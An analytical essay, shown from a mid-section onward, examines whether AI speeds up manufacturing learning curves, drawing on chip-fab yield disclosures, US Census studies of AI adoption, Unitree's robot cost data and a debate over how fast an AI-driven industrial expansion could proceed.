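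The company also changed how its fabs share what they learn. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes a programme that brings development and factory staff together. TSMC says the programme made transferring N2 to its fabs 20% faster than transferring N3. A central control system keeps recipes and tool settings the same across sites, so an improvement at one fab can quickly reach the others. These changes address the loss of knowledge between development and manufacturing that Hatch and Mowery found in the 1990s, and they could speed up learning with or without AI.

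#### An early lead for A14

The most striking recent figures are for A14, the process that TSMC plans to put into production in the second half of 2028. They come from a test chip full of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026) gives the yields of the same size of test chip on both processes:

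| Process | Earlier yield | Later yield |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | Over 50% in April 2023 | Over 80% in April 2024 |
| A14 | Over 80% in April 2026 | Close to 90% in July 2026 |

N2 went into production in late 2025, so it had passed 80% yield at least 18 months beforehand. A14 passed 80% at least 27 months before its planned start of production, which suggests it is more than half a year ahead of N2 at the same stage.

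A14's rate of improvement looks even better. Under the Poisson yield formula, a yield of 50% means an average of 0.69 fatal defects per test chip, 80% means 0.22 and 90% means 0.11. Defects therefore halved about every seven months on N2, but in three months on A14.

However, "over 80%" and "close to 90%" are imprecise. If the true yields were 84% and 88%, A14's defects fell only 27% in three months. At that rate they would take almost seven months to halve, about the same as N2's. The apparent acceleration could be entirely due to rounding.

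A14's lead is probably real, but Tom's Hardware attributes it partly to TSMC's experience with gate-all-around transistors, which A14 inherits from N2. Tom's Hardware also warns that the yield of a repetitive memory chip is a poor predictor of the yield of a commercial processor.

### Intel and Samsung

In August 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that defects on the company's next process, 14A, were falling faster than on any previous one. He added that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Intel's 22 nm process was at a similar stage in about 2010. If 22 nm is still the benchmark, Intel's engineers were able to reduce defects very quickly with the software of 2010, and several later processes did worse with better software.

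Zinsner gave no numbers, and a defect may not mean the same thing in both cases. Tom's Hardware points out that inspection tools have improved greatly in 16 years, so Intel may now count flaws it used to miss. A fast fall in defect density also doesn't show that the density is low. A process that goes from 4 defects per cm² to 1 has improved faster than one that goes from 0.4 to 0.2, but it still has five times the defect density.

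Intel's current process, 18A, has reached a yield of 70%, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. Its costs have fallen by 40%, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. At an ordinary learning rate of 20% per doubling of cumulative output, a 40% fall takes 2.3 doublings. A new fab making the same number of wafers every month would complete that many between the end of its first month and the end of its fifth. Without knowing how many wafers Intel made as costs fell, we can't tell whether the reduction reflects fast or slow learning.

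Samsung has had more trouble. It began mass production of its 2 nm process in 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* put the reported yield near 55% in August 2026, too low for the business to profit from advanced chips. Reports in May had already put the yield in the mid-50s, so it may have barely changed in three months, though both figures could come from the same source.

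Samsung has an AI agent for defect analysis and uses AI to speed up chip simulations, but these tools have not been enough to give it a good yield. They may still have helped, since nobody outside the company knows what the yield would have been without them.

Volume may be part of the reason. TSMC has about 11 times the revenue of Samsung's contract chipmaking business, so it has many more wafers and designs to learn from. Low yield can also keep volume low, because customers avoid a process with poor yield, which leaves the fab with fewer wafers to learn from. Construction of Samsung's Texas fab stalled through 2024 and into 2025, and both a shortage of committed customers and yield problems on the process it was meant to run were blamed in reports at the time. AI could help break this cycle if it let a fab learn more from each wafer, but Samsung's reported yields show no sign of that yet.

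### Why the figures don't give a learning rate

The table lists what each disclosure uses as its horizontal axis, and what else an analyst would need to calculate a learning rate.

| Process | Reported result | Axis | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 0.10–0.11 defects per cm², better than N7 | Time since production began | Wafers made, effect of having fewer steps |
| TSMC N2 | Defects falling about as on N3, later somewhat better | Time before and after mass production | Defect densities, wafers made |
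| TSMC A14 | Test-chip yield close to 90% | Date and stage of development | Exact yields, test wafers used |
| Intel 18A | 70% yield, costs down 40% | Date | Chip size, wafers made |
| Intel 14A | Fastest fall in defects since 22 nm | Stage of development | Defect densities, a constant definition of a defect |
| Samsung 2 nm | Yield near 55% | Date | Chip size, wafers made |

None of them measures progress by the number of wafers made. A time axis helps customers see when chips will arrive, but it can't show whether a fab is learning more from each wafer or just making more wafers. A stage axis is even less reliable, because the company decides when mass production begins. If it waits another two quarters, its defect density at the official start will be lower, and the process will look better than its predecessor even if it improved no faster.

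Chip size matters just as much. A 55% yield on a 2 cm² chip implies 0.30 defects per cm², while a 70% yield on a 1 cm² chip implies 0.36, so the process with the lower yield would have the lower defect density. Their yield percentages alone are therefore not enough to rank Intel above Samsung.

Some comparisons mix different kinds of yield. The news report *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* compares Samsung's yield, in the mid-50s percent, with TSMC's yield of more than 98%. The TSMC figure is for packaging, which connects finished chips to one another, so it does not measure how many transistors were made correctly on N2.

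Companies also choose what to announce. They present a process at conferences when its defects fall unusually fast, but usually say only that a slow one is on track. The published claims will therefore make the industry's progress look faster than it is, even if every one is true.

There is also no comparison group without AI, because TSMC, Intel and Samsung all use it in their fabs. TSMC could create one for a new tool by introducing it at its five N2 phases at different times, but it has the phases copy each other's improvements as quickly as possible, which would soon weaken the comparison.

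### Computers are already part of the baseline

Fabs have used statistical process control, which separates normal variation from signs of trouble, for decades, and have long relied on design software and automated control. Historical learning rates already include the benefits of these tools, so even with perfect records, the comparison would be between AI and earlier uses of computers.

David Mowery, who had studied learning in chip fabs with Hatch, told a National Academies workshop that chip manufacturing had "benefited enormously" from computers in process control, data capture and analysis (National Research Council, *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy*, 2002). But he said that developing a new process still involved a lot of trial and error and remarkably little simulation.

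Mowery's example was Intel's "copy exactly" policy. When Intel moved a process to another fab, it copied everything, down to the length of the pipes and the position of the equipment, because its engineers did not fully understand which details mattered. Mowery compared this with the chemical industry of the 1940s and 1950s, which developed processes slowly in pilot plants before computers could simulate reactions. Mowery thought a similar change in chipmaking could have a "transformative effect", but only once scientists understood the processes better.

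Chipmakers have also bought software for finding yield problems for decades. PDF Solutions, an American company founded in 1991, combines data from tools, measurements and tests to trace the causes of bad chips. *The Yield Partnership* (Nenni, 2026), an enthusiastic account of the company's work with Intel on 18A, says that 18 of the top 20 chip companies have worked with PDF Solutions. Intel may well benefit from the newer AI features, but it is upgrading an established kind of tool.

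The earlier computers did not visibly raise the learning rate. Irwin and Klenow estimated a rate of 21% for the 4K memory chip and 17% for the 1M chip, which came out more than a decade later, after computers had spread further through the industry. Two estimates are too few to establish a trend.

Computers may have kept the learning curve from getting flatter. Suppose a new generation of chips is so much harder to make that the learning rate would drop from 20% to 17%, but better software brings it back to 20%. The software has helped a great deal, but the measured rate hasn't changed. AI could help just as much without changing the measured rate either. The rate would rise above its historical norm only if AI improved learning more than the earlier software did, or if the difficulty of making chips stopped increasing so quickly.

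Simulation may be the use of AI most likely to raise learning rates above the historical trend. Earlier computers already helped fabs control processes and analyse data, so AI that does the same work somewhat better might only continue that trend. They helped much less with predicting how an untried process would behave. If AI can do that reliably, it would add a source of improvement that is mostly missing from the historical rate.

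### The yield ceiling

Faster yield learning can reduce costs only while a fab still makes defective chips. The table shows the most a fab can save by raising yield to 100%, assuming its spending per wafer stays the same. It also shows how many doublings of output would save as much at a 20% learning rate.

| Yield now | Largest possible fall in cost per good chip | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
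| 10% | 90% | 10.3 |
| 55% | 45% | 2.7 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.1 |

Going from 90% to 100% saves less than a single ordinary doubling, so a fab near the ceiling needs another source of savings.

TSMC's packaging yields already have little room to improve. Its CoWoS technology mounts processors and memory side by side on a shared base to make large modules for AI. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026) reports yields above 98% for a version 5.5 times as large as the biggest area that a lithography tool can expose at once. By August the best products had reached 99%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). At 98%, eliminating every remaining failure would reduce the cost of a working module by 2%. Intel's rival technology reportedly yields about 90%, so matching TSMC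 would give Intel a one-time saving of about 8% per working module.

Larger chips can leave more room for yields to improve. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 5 cm² chip has a yield of only 61%. Halving the defect density would raise that to 78% and cut the chip's cost by 22%. TSMC expects its shipments of chips larger than 5 cm² to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026, largely because of AI. Reducing defects is therefore still worth a lot to the makers of these chips, although they can often salvage a faulty chip by switching off the damaged part.

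#### What can keep costs falling

A fab with a high yield can still lower its costs by getting more wafers out of its equipment. Most of the AI that TSMC describes publicly is meant to do this. The company uses software to schedule wafers, decide when to clean a chamber and search for settings that make tools more productive. TSMC also says that AI has cut the time needed to prepare new tools for volume production by more than 20%, according to Tom's Hardware.

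Suppose equipment accounts for 60% of the cost of a wafer, and better scheduling with AI gets 10% more wafers out of the same tools. Each wafer then costs about 5.5% less. That is a worthwhile saving, but a tool can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so the savings from scheduling eventually run out too. After that, the tools themselves have to become faster or cheaper for equipment costs per wafer to keep falling.

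In the past, putting more transistors on each wafer has lowered costs much more than improving yields has, as the gap between DRAM's learning rates within and across generations suggests. TSMC expects A14 to fit about 20% more transistors into a given area than N2 for a typical mix of circuits. At the same cost per wafer and the same yield, each transistor would cost about 17% less.

However, a new process rarely starts with the same cost or yield. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. An analyst quoted in *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) attributed the drop mainly to the early stages of N2 production, which had grown from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue. Faster yield learning would shorten this expensive period for each new process.

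To steepen the longer-run curve, AI would have to make new processes arrive more often or cut costs more each time. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that developing a process, building the fabs and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). Packaging has sped up more. TSMC has reportedly cut the time between generations of its CoWoS packaging from about two years to one, which it attributes to working with suppliers earlier, testing whole systems and sharing data.

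A14 is due about three years after N2. If its 17% saving per transistor were typical, density alone would cut costs by about 6% a year. If AI shortened the gap to two years without shrinking the gains, costs would fall by about 9% a year. If output kept growing at the same rate, the learning curve would be steeper for as long as new processes kept coming at that pace.

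## Checking factories outside the chip industry

Chipmakers choose which yields to announce, but government surveys include factories where AI did badly. In the largest study based on such surveys, American manufacturers became less productive at first when they adopted AI, and early adopters later grew slightly faster than other firms. Neither result is a learning rate, but one company has published enough sales and cost data to attempt to estimate one for robots. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience.

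### What the US Census data cover

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of manufacturers. About 28,500 plants supplied data for 2021. The survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a goal people have chosen. It asked whether plants used AI in six functions, including production scheduling, quality control and equipment maintenance, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision. It asked about ordinary predictive statistics separately so that managers wouldn't count those as AI.

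A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI and that AI covered about 8% of production. Managers most often named cost as an obstacle (43%), and 28% saw no use for AI in their plant.

A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. Since hardly any manufacturer used AI in 2012, the researchers could compare each firm's 2017 data with its 2012 data. They then followed the surviving firms to 2021.

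### How large the early loss was

The study combines the survey answers into an index of AI use and estimates what happens when a plant or firm scores one standard deviation higher. Its main measure is total factor productivity, the output a factory gets from given amounts of labour, equipment and other inputs.

| Comparison | Estimated loss of productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants with more and less AI, 2021 | 1.3% |
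| The same firms before and after adopting AI, 2012–2017 | 1.9% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, 2021 | 44% |

The 44% has attracted the most attention, but it applies to few factories. It comes from an instrumental variable, a factor that should change how much AI a plant uses without affecting its productivity in any other way. The steps are easiest to follow for labour productivity:

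1. About 12% of managers said that a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed its use.
2. The other plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, after adjusting for size, industry, management and other differences.
3. Their labour productivity was about 6% lower.
4. If AI caused that whole gap, a full standard deviation of AI use would reduce labour productivity by about 54%. Allowing for equipment as well gives the 44% loss of total factor productivity.

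The last step multiplies the observed gap by about 12, so a small error in the gap becomes a large error in the result. If a third of the gap had some other cause, the 54% loss would shrink to 40%. Another cause is quite possible, because managers who have never seriously considered AI may not name expertise as an obstacle. The 12% who did name it could therefore be running more ambitious and more productive plants.

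McElheran and colleagues tested whether expertise was linked to productivity in some way other than through AI use. They looked at small custom workshops and single-plant companies, where having the expertise did not lead to more AI use. If there were another link, a productivity gap should have appeared there too. They found no significant gap, but the margins of error were wide enough to include a gap of 6%.

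They also warn against treating the 44% loss as typical. That figure applies to the roughly 3% of plants that would adopt AI only if they already had the expertise, and these plants had digitized less of their information than most. For an ordinary manufacturer, a loss of 1% or 2% is a better guide.

### Later growth and the age of the firm

Among firms that survived to 2021, each standard deviation of AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity. McElheran and colleagues call the pattern a J-curve because performance dips before it rises. But if the average firm's productivity fell 1.9% at first and then rose 0.3% every four years, it would need more than 20 years to recover. This is only a rough comparison, because the two figures use different measures of productivity. The later gains may be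 overstated, since the data exclude firms that failed and the researchers could not fully adjust for better firms adopting AI first.

The averages hide a large difference between young and old firms. The table applies the study's published coefficients to firms of three ages.

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
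| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | About zero |

On these estimates, firms younger than about 13 years had no dip. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also lost less than others.

Older plants may have lost productivity because AI displaced a good way of learning. In plants at least 25 years old, AI adoption led managers to drop established practices, such as having frontline workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues compare these practices with the whiteboards that workers used to report problems at the car plant Levitt, List and Syverson studied. If AI replaces the people who notice that two parts don't fit, a factory could learn less from each unit, even while its software collects more data.

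McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to the abandoned management practices, because poorer management accounts for a 32% loss and the total loss is 68%. But losses compound, so a plant that has already lost 32% would have to lose another 53% of what remains to reach 68%. Management therefore explains closer to a third of the total, which is the share they gave in their April 2025 draft.

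Plants without AI also seem to have benefited when other plants in the same company used it, with labour productivity about 40% higher by the study's estimate. This estimate relies on the same instrument as the 44% loss, so its size is doubtful. If the effect is real, comparing plants within one company would make AI look worse than it is.

### How a dip can look like faster learning

Suppose a factory has a learning rate of 20%. Installing AI disrupts production and raises costs by 10% during the first doubling of output. By the end of the second doubling, the disruption is over and AI permanently lowers costs by 5%.

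| Doublings since adoption | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Measured learning rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 80 | 88 | 12% |
| 2 | 64 | 61 | 31% |
| 3 | 51 | 49 | 20% |

Learning appears to slow and then speed up sharply, although AI has produced only a small one-off gain. An analyst whose data began at the bottom of the dip would report a learning rate of about 26% over the next two doublings. A study of AI in factories therefore needs cost records from before installation and from long after it.

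The Census results can't show whether the underlying learning rate changed, because they compare productivity between dates, not between doublings of output. They also can't show which uses of AI helped, because too few plants used AI for scheduling, inspection or maintenance for the researchers to report separate results under the Census Bureau's confidentiality rules. The combined results might therefore include both savings from AI in maintenance and losses from a badly planned inspection system.

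The survey predates ChatGPT, and the figures on later growth cover firms that had adopted AI by 2017. McElheran and colleagues reported the same pattern in an abstract for a July 2026 conference, but they used the same surveys. Today's models may need less in-house expertise, which would make adoption easier. Factories would still have to rearrange equipment, retrain workers and decide which old routines to keep, so better software would not necessarily remove the dip.

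### Newer studies of companies

Evidence from other countries and later years is mixed on whether AI raises productivity. The Dais' *Waiting for Takeoff* found no significant relationship between Canadian firms' adoption of AI in 2020 or 2021 and either the level or the growth of their total factor productivity one to two years later.

Song's *AI and Productivity in South Korea* also found limited evidence of an overall gain, using data on firms and plants. The gains seemed concentrated in companies with several plants, where AI adoption narrowed the productivity gap between plants by 25%. This is consistent with the benefit to sister plants in the American data, since software developed at one site can be copied to another. But narrowing the gap would be a one-off gain, as it is when weak fabs catch up with the best.

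American companies did better in a more recent study, *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), which measures a firm's AI investment by the growth in the share of its workers who have AI skills. According to ITIF, an American think tank, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with 7.5 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity between 2018 and 2024, or about 1.25 points a year.

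An extra 1.25% annual fall in costs would raise a product's measured learning rate from 20% to 21% if its cumulative output doubled every year, and to about 29% if it doubled every ten years.

The newer study, by Babina and colleagues, traces the productivity gains to organization capital, the lasting knowledge that a firm acquires by doing its work. McElheran and colleagues found that AI destroyed such knowledge in older plants. Both could be right, because a company that hires people to build AI around its own processes may learn a lot, while a plant that replaces its old routines with AI may lose knowledge. But Babina and colleagues studied whole companies, so their results don't show that the companies' factories improved.

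AI may bring smaller gains in factories than in offices. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that AI had raised labour productivity, with the largest effects in finance and high-skill services.

### A learning rate for robots

Robots are an important test because an industrial explosion would need very large numbers of them. Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for the Chinese robot maker's share listing, gives unit sales and total production costs for three years. Dividing total costs by unit sales gives the average cost of a robot.

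| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Humanoid robots sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |

Unitree's average cost per four-legged robot fell by 39% in two years. To calculate a learning rate from this, an analyst also needs to know how many robots the company had made before 2023. The next table uses sales as a stand-in for output and gives the learning rate under three assumptions.

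| Four-legged robots made before 2023 | Learning rate, 2023–2025 | 2023–2024 only | 2024–2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 17% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 40% | 15% |

The estimated learning rate for the whole period ranges from mediocre to impressive, depending on what is assumed for a number missing from the three-year record. The data also cover only 1.7 to 3.4 doublings. Under all three assumptions, the learning rate was lower in the second interval than in the first, so the data show no sign of the curve getting steeper.

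Changes in the mix of products make even these figures doubtful. The Go2, a cheaper consumer model, made up a larger share of sales in 2024, which would have lowered the average cost even if no model had become cheaper to build. Unitree says the unit costs of its main products did fall. It credits larger volumes, better production processes and savings on purchases, and does not list AI as a reason.

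Prices can overstate the learning rate, as they did for humanoids. Between 2024 and 2025 the average price fell by 36% but the average cost by only 23%, as Unitree cut prices in response to competition. Cumulative humanoid sales doubled almost four times, so the learning rate was about 11% for price and 7% for cost. But humanoids share some components with the four-legged robots, which Unitree already had experience making. If both kinds of robot sold since 2023 are counted, cumulative sales doubled fewer than two times, and the same fall in cost gives a learning rate of 13%.

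Advertised prices are an even worse measure of cost. Unitree's G1 humanoid went on sale in 2024 at a starting price of 85,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. That is about half the average price Unitree received for a humanoid in 2025. Comparing the price of an early H1 with the starting price of a G1 would also mean comparing a full-size robot with a smaller one.

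#### Where AI could cut the cost

Materials accounted for 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, labour for 8% and factory overheads for 10%. If AI halved both labour and overheads, the robots would cost 9% less to make. At a 20% learning rate, less than half a doubling of cumulative output would produce the same saving. Larger savings would have to come from using less material, redesigning components or making suppliers more efficient.

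Unitree's reported spending on AI has so far gone mostly toward what its robots can do. Its research spending on cloud computing rose from 1.2 million yuan in 2024 to 15.2 million in 2025 as it worked on large AI models. Out of a research budget of 145 million yuan, it spent 21 million on a general model for robots and 3 million on learning algorithms for movement. Such work could make robots much more useful without making them cheaper to build.

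### Assembly lines and chip fabs

Factories that assemble parts can usually test a change much faster than a fab. If an assembly line needs one day to build a test batch and engineers need two days to analyse it, instant analysis would let them run three times as many cycles, compared with 1.5 times in the earlier fab example. AI that interprets results and chooses the next trial therefore helps more where production cycles are short.

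Quick physical trials weaken the case for simulation, however. Replacing a two-month wafer trial with a simulation can save a great deal of time, but simulating a bracket saves little if engineers can build and test a real one by the next afternoon. Computation would help such a factory learn more from each unit, but the factory would have less reason to replace physical units with simulated ones.

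Assembled products also tend to provide less data. A single wafer can yield 600 chips, each with its own test result, while a robot may get only a pass or a fail at the end of the line. If a change halves the share of faulty robots from 2% to 1%, engineers need about 480 robots built with the change and 480 without it for a 90% chance that the improved group has fewer faulty robots. Building both groups would take nearly two weeks of Unitree's entire output at its 2025 sales rate, even if every robot were the same model.

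Better measurement would reduce this number. Suppose the fault occurs when a gap between two parts is too wide or too narrow, and the gap follows a bell curve centred on its target. If cameras measure the gap on every robot, engineers can look for a narrower spread instead of waiting for failures, and would need only about 160 robots from each version, or four days of output.

The shorter cycle is probably the more important of the two differences, and it favours computation. An assembly plant can add cameras and sensors, while a fab can't avoid most of the time its wafers spend in processing. But AI also needs repetition. In the Census study, the estimated loss from AI was smaller, and not statistically significant, in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow. Unitree released its H1 in 2023, its G1 in 2024 and two more humanoids in 2025. A company that changes its products this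 often will have few identical robots to learn from, unless the new models keep most of the old parts.

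## What AI-driven learning would mean for a rapid industrial expansion

If robots could do all the work of building more robots, any fall in their cost would let them multiply faster, so the learning rate would affect how fast the whole economy could grow. Forecasters disagree about whether very capable AI would raise the learning rate. But early in such an expansion, a large one-off gain could save more time than a permanently higher rate.

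### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, sketch how this feedback loop might develop in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they present as a rough note. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold through more productive workers (about 2 times), better-run companies (3 times) and office workers moving into manual jobs (2 times). These gains are one-off, and some industries would see little of them. Metal and chemical plants, for example, already run day and night, as a reader pointed out in the comments.

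Later, robots would take over the physical work, including making robots and the factories that produce them. Growth could then continue without more human workers. To estimate how long the number of robots would take to double, Davidson and Hadshar compare what American manufacturers produce in a year with the equipment and buildings they use. In 2022 they produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might speed this up by a factor of two to four, so they settle on a year or less. (The article prints billions instead of trillions, a slip that doesn't affect the ratio.)

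Their other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for another one. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as an average labourer, would do about $240,000 of work a year. At $100,000 per robot, it would pay for a second one in five months. The estimate rises back to about a year after including the cost of quickly building new factories.

Unitree already makes humanoids for well under $10,000, although they can't do most manual jobs. If a robot that cheap could do $240,000 of work a year, its work would cover the price of another robot in about two weeks, far less time than it takes to build a factory. The price of the robot may therefore matter less than the cost and speed of building everything around it.

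With fixed technology, the time it takes to double the number of robots and factories stays the same. If they become half as expensive, the same output can pay for twice as many, and the doubling time halves.

### How many doublings halve the cost

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected estimates for related industries. They express each estimate as n, the number of doublings of cumulative production it takes to halve the cost, which makes the learning rate 1 − 2^(-1/n).

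| Industry | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which implies a learning rate of 13% to 50%. The 50% in the last row comes from ARK Invest, an investment company that doesn't publish the underlying data. Unitree's sales and costs suggest slower learning. The estimates for its four-legged robots are 14% to 25%, which means that cost halves every 2.4 to 4.6 doublings. The estimates for its humanoids are 7% to 13%, which means that cost halves every five to ten doublings. These estimates cover only a few years, but they don't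 support the 50% figure.

The Moore's law row's 97% learning rate looks even stranger, since it means a $100 product would cost $3 after one doubling of output. The row's 0.2 comes from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which compared technological progress with research effort instead of production. The industry's research effort on chips grew about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, or about four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, roughly once every two years. Dividing four by 21 gives 0.2.

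The table's figure of 0.2 for transistors counts doublings of research, which grew far more slowly than production. Lafond and colleagues' learning rate of 44% means that the cost of transistors halves every 1.2 doublings of cumulative output, six times as many. The rows for agriculture and the whole economy also count research. Davidson and Hadshar explain this in a footnote and assume that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did. That assumption might be reasonable, but anyone who reads 0.2 as a production learning rate will expect much too fast an acceleration.

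### Would a superintelligence have a steeper curve?

In the comments under *The Industrial Explosion*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that the number of doublings should depend on intelligence. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should need fewer, he said, because it could learn faster, with fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. The article had assumed AI only as good as top human experts.

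Davidson replied that if a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each experiment and each unit, the learning rate would not change. Robots might reach a doubling time of one month at a population of 10 billion instead of 100 billion, and would then follow the usual pattern.

The algebra of one-off gains supports Davidson. A tenfold increase in learning per unit is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, the same number as between 10 billion and 100 billion.

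#### Ten-year-olds and car companies

Kokotajlo then asked whether the argument works in the other direction. If ten-year-olds made robots with their wealthy parents' money, he asked, would they simply need to make ten times as many as Tesla to reach the same price and quality? Davidson thought they would more likely get stuck, and might never make a working robot or get the price below some enormous figure.

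Kokotajlo also predicted that car company data would show different learning rates at different companies. Davidson agreed, but expected the rates to converge if output kept growing by several orders of magnitude.

The prediction is probably right, since wartime shipyards learned at different speeds from one another, and so did chip fabs. But it can't settle the argument, because companies rarely make comparable products for long enough to show whether a difference in the slope of their learning curves is lasting or temporary.

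In the search models, greater skill steepens the learning curve only if the advantage it gives grows as the product improves. The children would probably fall further behind as the robots became more complicated, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But a superintelligence might not widen its lead over expert engineers in the same way, because the engineers already understand much of what the children don't.

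#### The growing ratio

Davidson's main objection was that a permanently steeper learning curve has "wild consequences". With such a curve, a superintelligence might begin by learning ten times as much from each robot as humans would, but the ratio would eventually exceed 1,000. Davidson saw no reason why the ratio should keep growing.

By the article's figures, the Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoids if they were as energy-efficient as people and used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. That is a billion times the number made by 2025, or about 30 doublings. For the learning rate to stay at 30% instead of 20% through all 30 doublings, the superintelligence would eventually have to learn about 240,000 times as much from each robot as humans would have. That may be possible, but faster thinking is not a sufficient explanation of how it would happen.

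#### Plateaus

Kokotajlo answered that the ratio does become extreme if humans reach a plateau, because once they can't reduce the price any further, no amount of extra production will let them catch up. Firewood probably cost about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, even though output grew hugely, until the industrial revolution brought mechanised logging.

Davidson accepted that costs level off as a technology nears its limits, and that research then has to find a new approach. But in that case, humans would have stopped making progress while AI continued along the same learning curve.

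Suppose human engineers cut the cost of a robot by 20% per doubling until it reaches $20,000, and then can't reduce it further. If AI continues to cut the cost by 20% per doubling, the robot will cost about $6,600 after five more doublings. That is a two-thirds reduction without exceeding the historical learning rate.

Many plateaus in manufacturing learning come from limits that AI would also face, such as the ceiling on yield and the cost of materials. AI would have an advantage only if the obstacle was a problem human engineers couldn't solve, or if it could find a design that used cheaper materials.

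#### Getting it right first time

Kokotajlo's other examples were about avoiding trial and error altogether. Food scientists can detect a toxic chemical in a new product and add a cooking step to remove it, while an ancient society might have needed thousands of years to find that step. Modern engineers can calculate the forces on a rope bridge, so they could build one that carried the intended load on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed about a thousand failures.

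If a first attempt is as good as the thousandth would have been, learning per unit rises a thousandfold, which cuts the cost by 89% at a learning rate of 20%. But this gain happens only once unless engineers can repeat it with each later improvement, as in guided search with a constant chance of success.

The bridge is also an easy case because engineers know the relevant physics. Chip engineers often don't fully understand the physics of their processes, as Intel's "copy exactly" policy showed, and even a superintelligence would need to experiment on real wafers to learn the rest. AI therefore seems more likely to get a robot's frame right the first time than the chips that control it.

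#### Davidson's partial concession

Davidson eventually accepted part of Kokotajlo's case. If learning slows because people become less productive at improving a technology as it gets more complex, a superintelligence might be less affected and have a steeper learning curve. But Davidson thought the usual explanation was that improving a complex technology takes exponentially more work. McNerney's model allows for both views, since its exponent depends on both the interactions between parts and how good inventors are at improving each part.

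Davidson also suggested that the scientific method let humans learn far more from each trial. A superintelligence might discover an equally large improvement in methods for developing technology, and learn 10,000 times as much per trial as humans do. If the gain arrived gradually, it would look much like a permanently steeper learning curve.

Over a limited expansion, the distinction matters much less in practice. A 10,000-fold gain spread evenly over 30 doublings would raise a 20% learning rate to about 28% throughout. The curve would return to 20% afterwards, but by then the Earth would have no room for more robots. Kokotajlo concluded that some combination of steeper curves and several one-off gains would make the industrial explosion significantly faster, which could be true even if Davidson is right about the long-run slope.

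### What each kind of gain would save

Ten doublings would take the world from 100,000 humanoid robots to about 100 million. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time then falls in proportion to cost. At a learning rate of 20%, the total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8^10) ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 years

The table compares this with other cases. The last column assumes that three months of the original year can never be shortened, perhaps because concrete has to set or some materials never get cheaper.

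| Case | Ten doublings | Ten doublings with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 20% learning rate | 4.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% learning rate | 3.2 years | 4.9 years |
| 20%, after a tenfold gain in learning per unit | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 20%, with the tenfold gain on new units only | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 20%, with the tenfold gain after five doublings | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |

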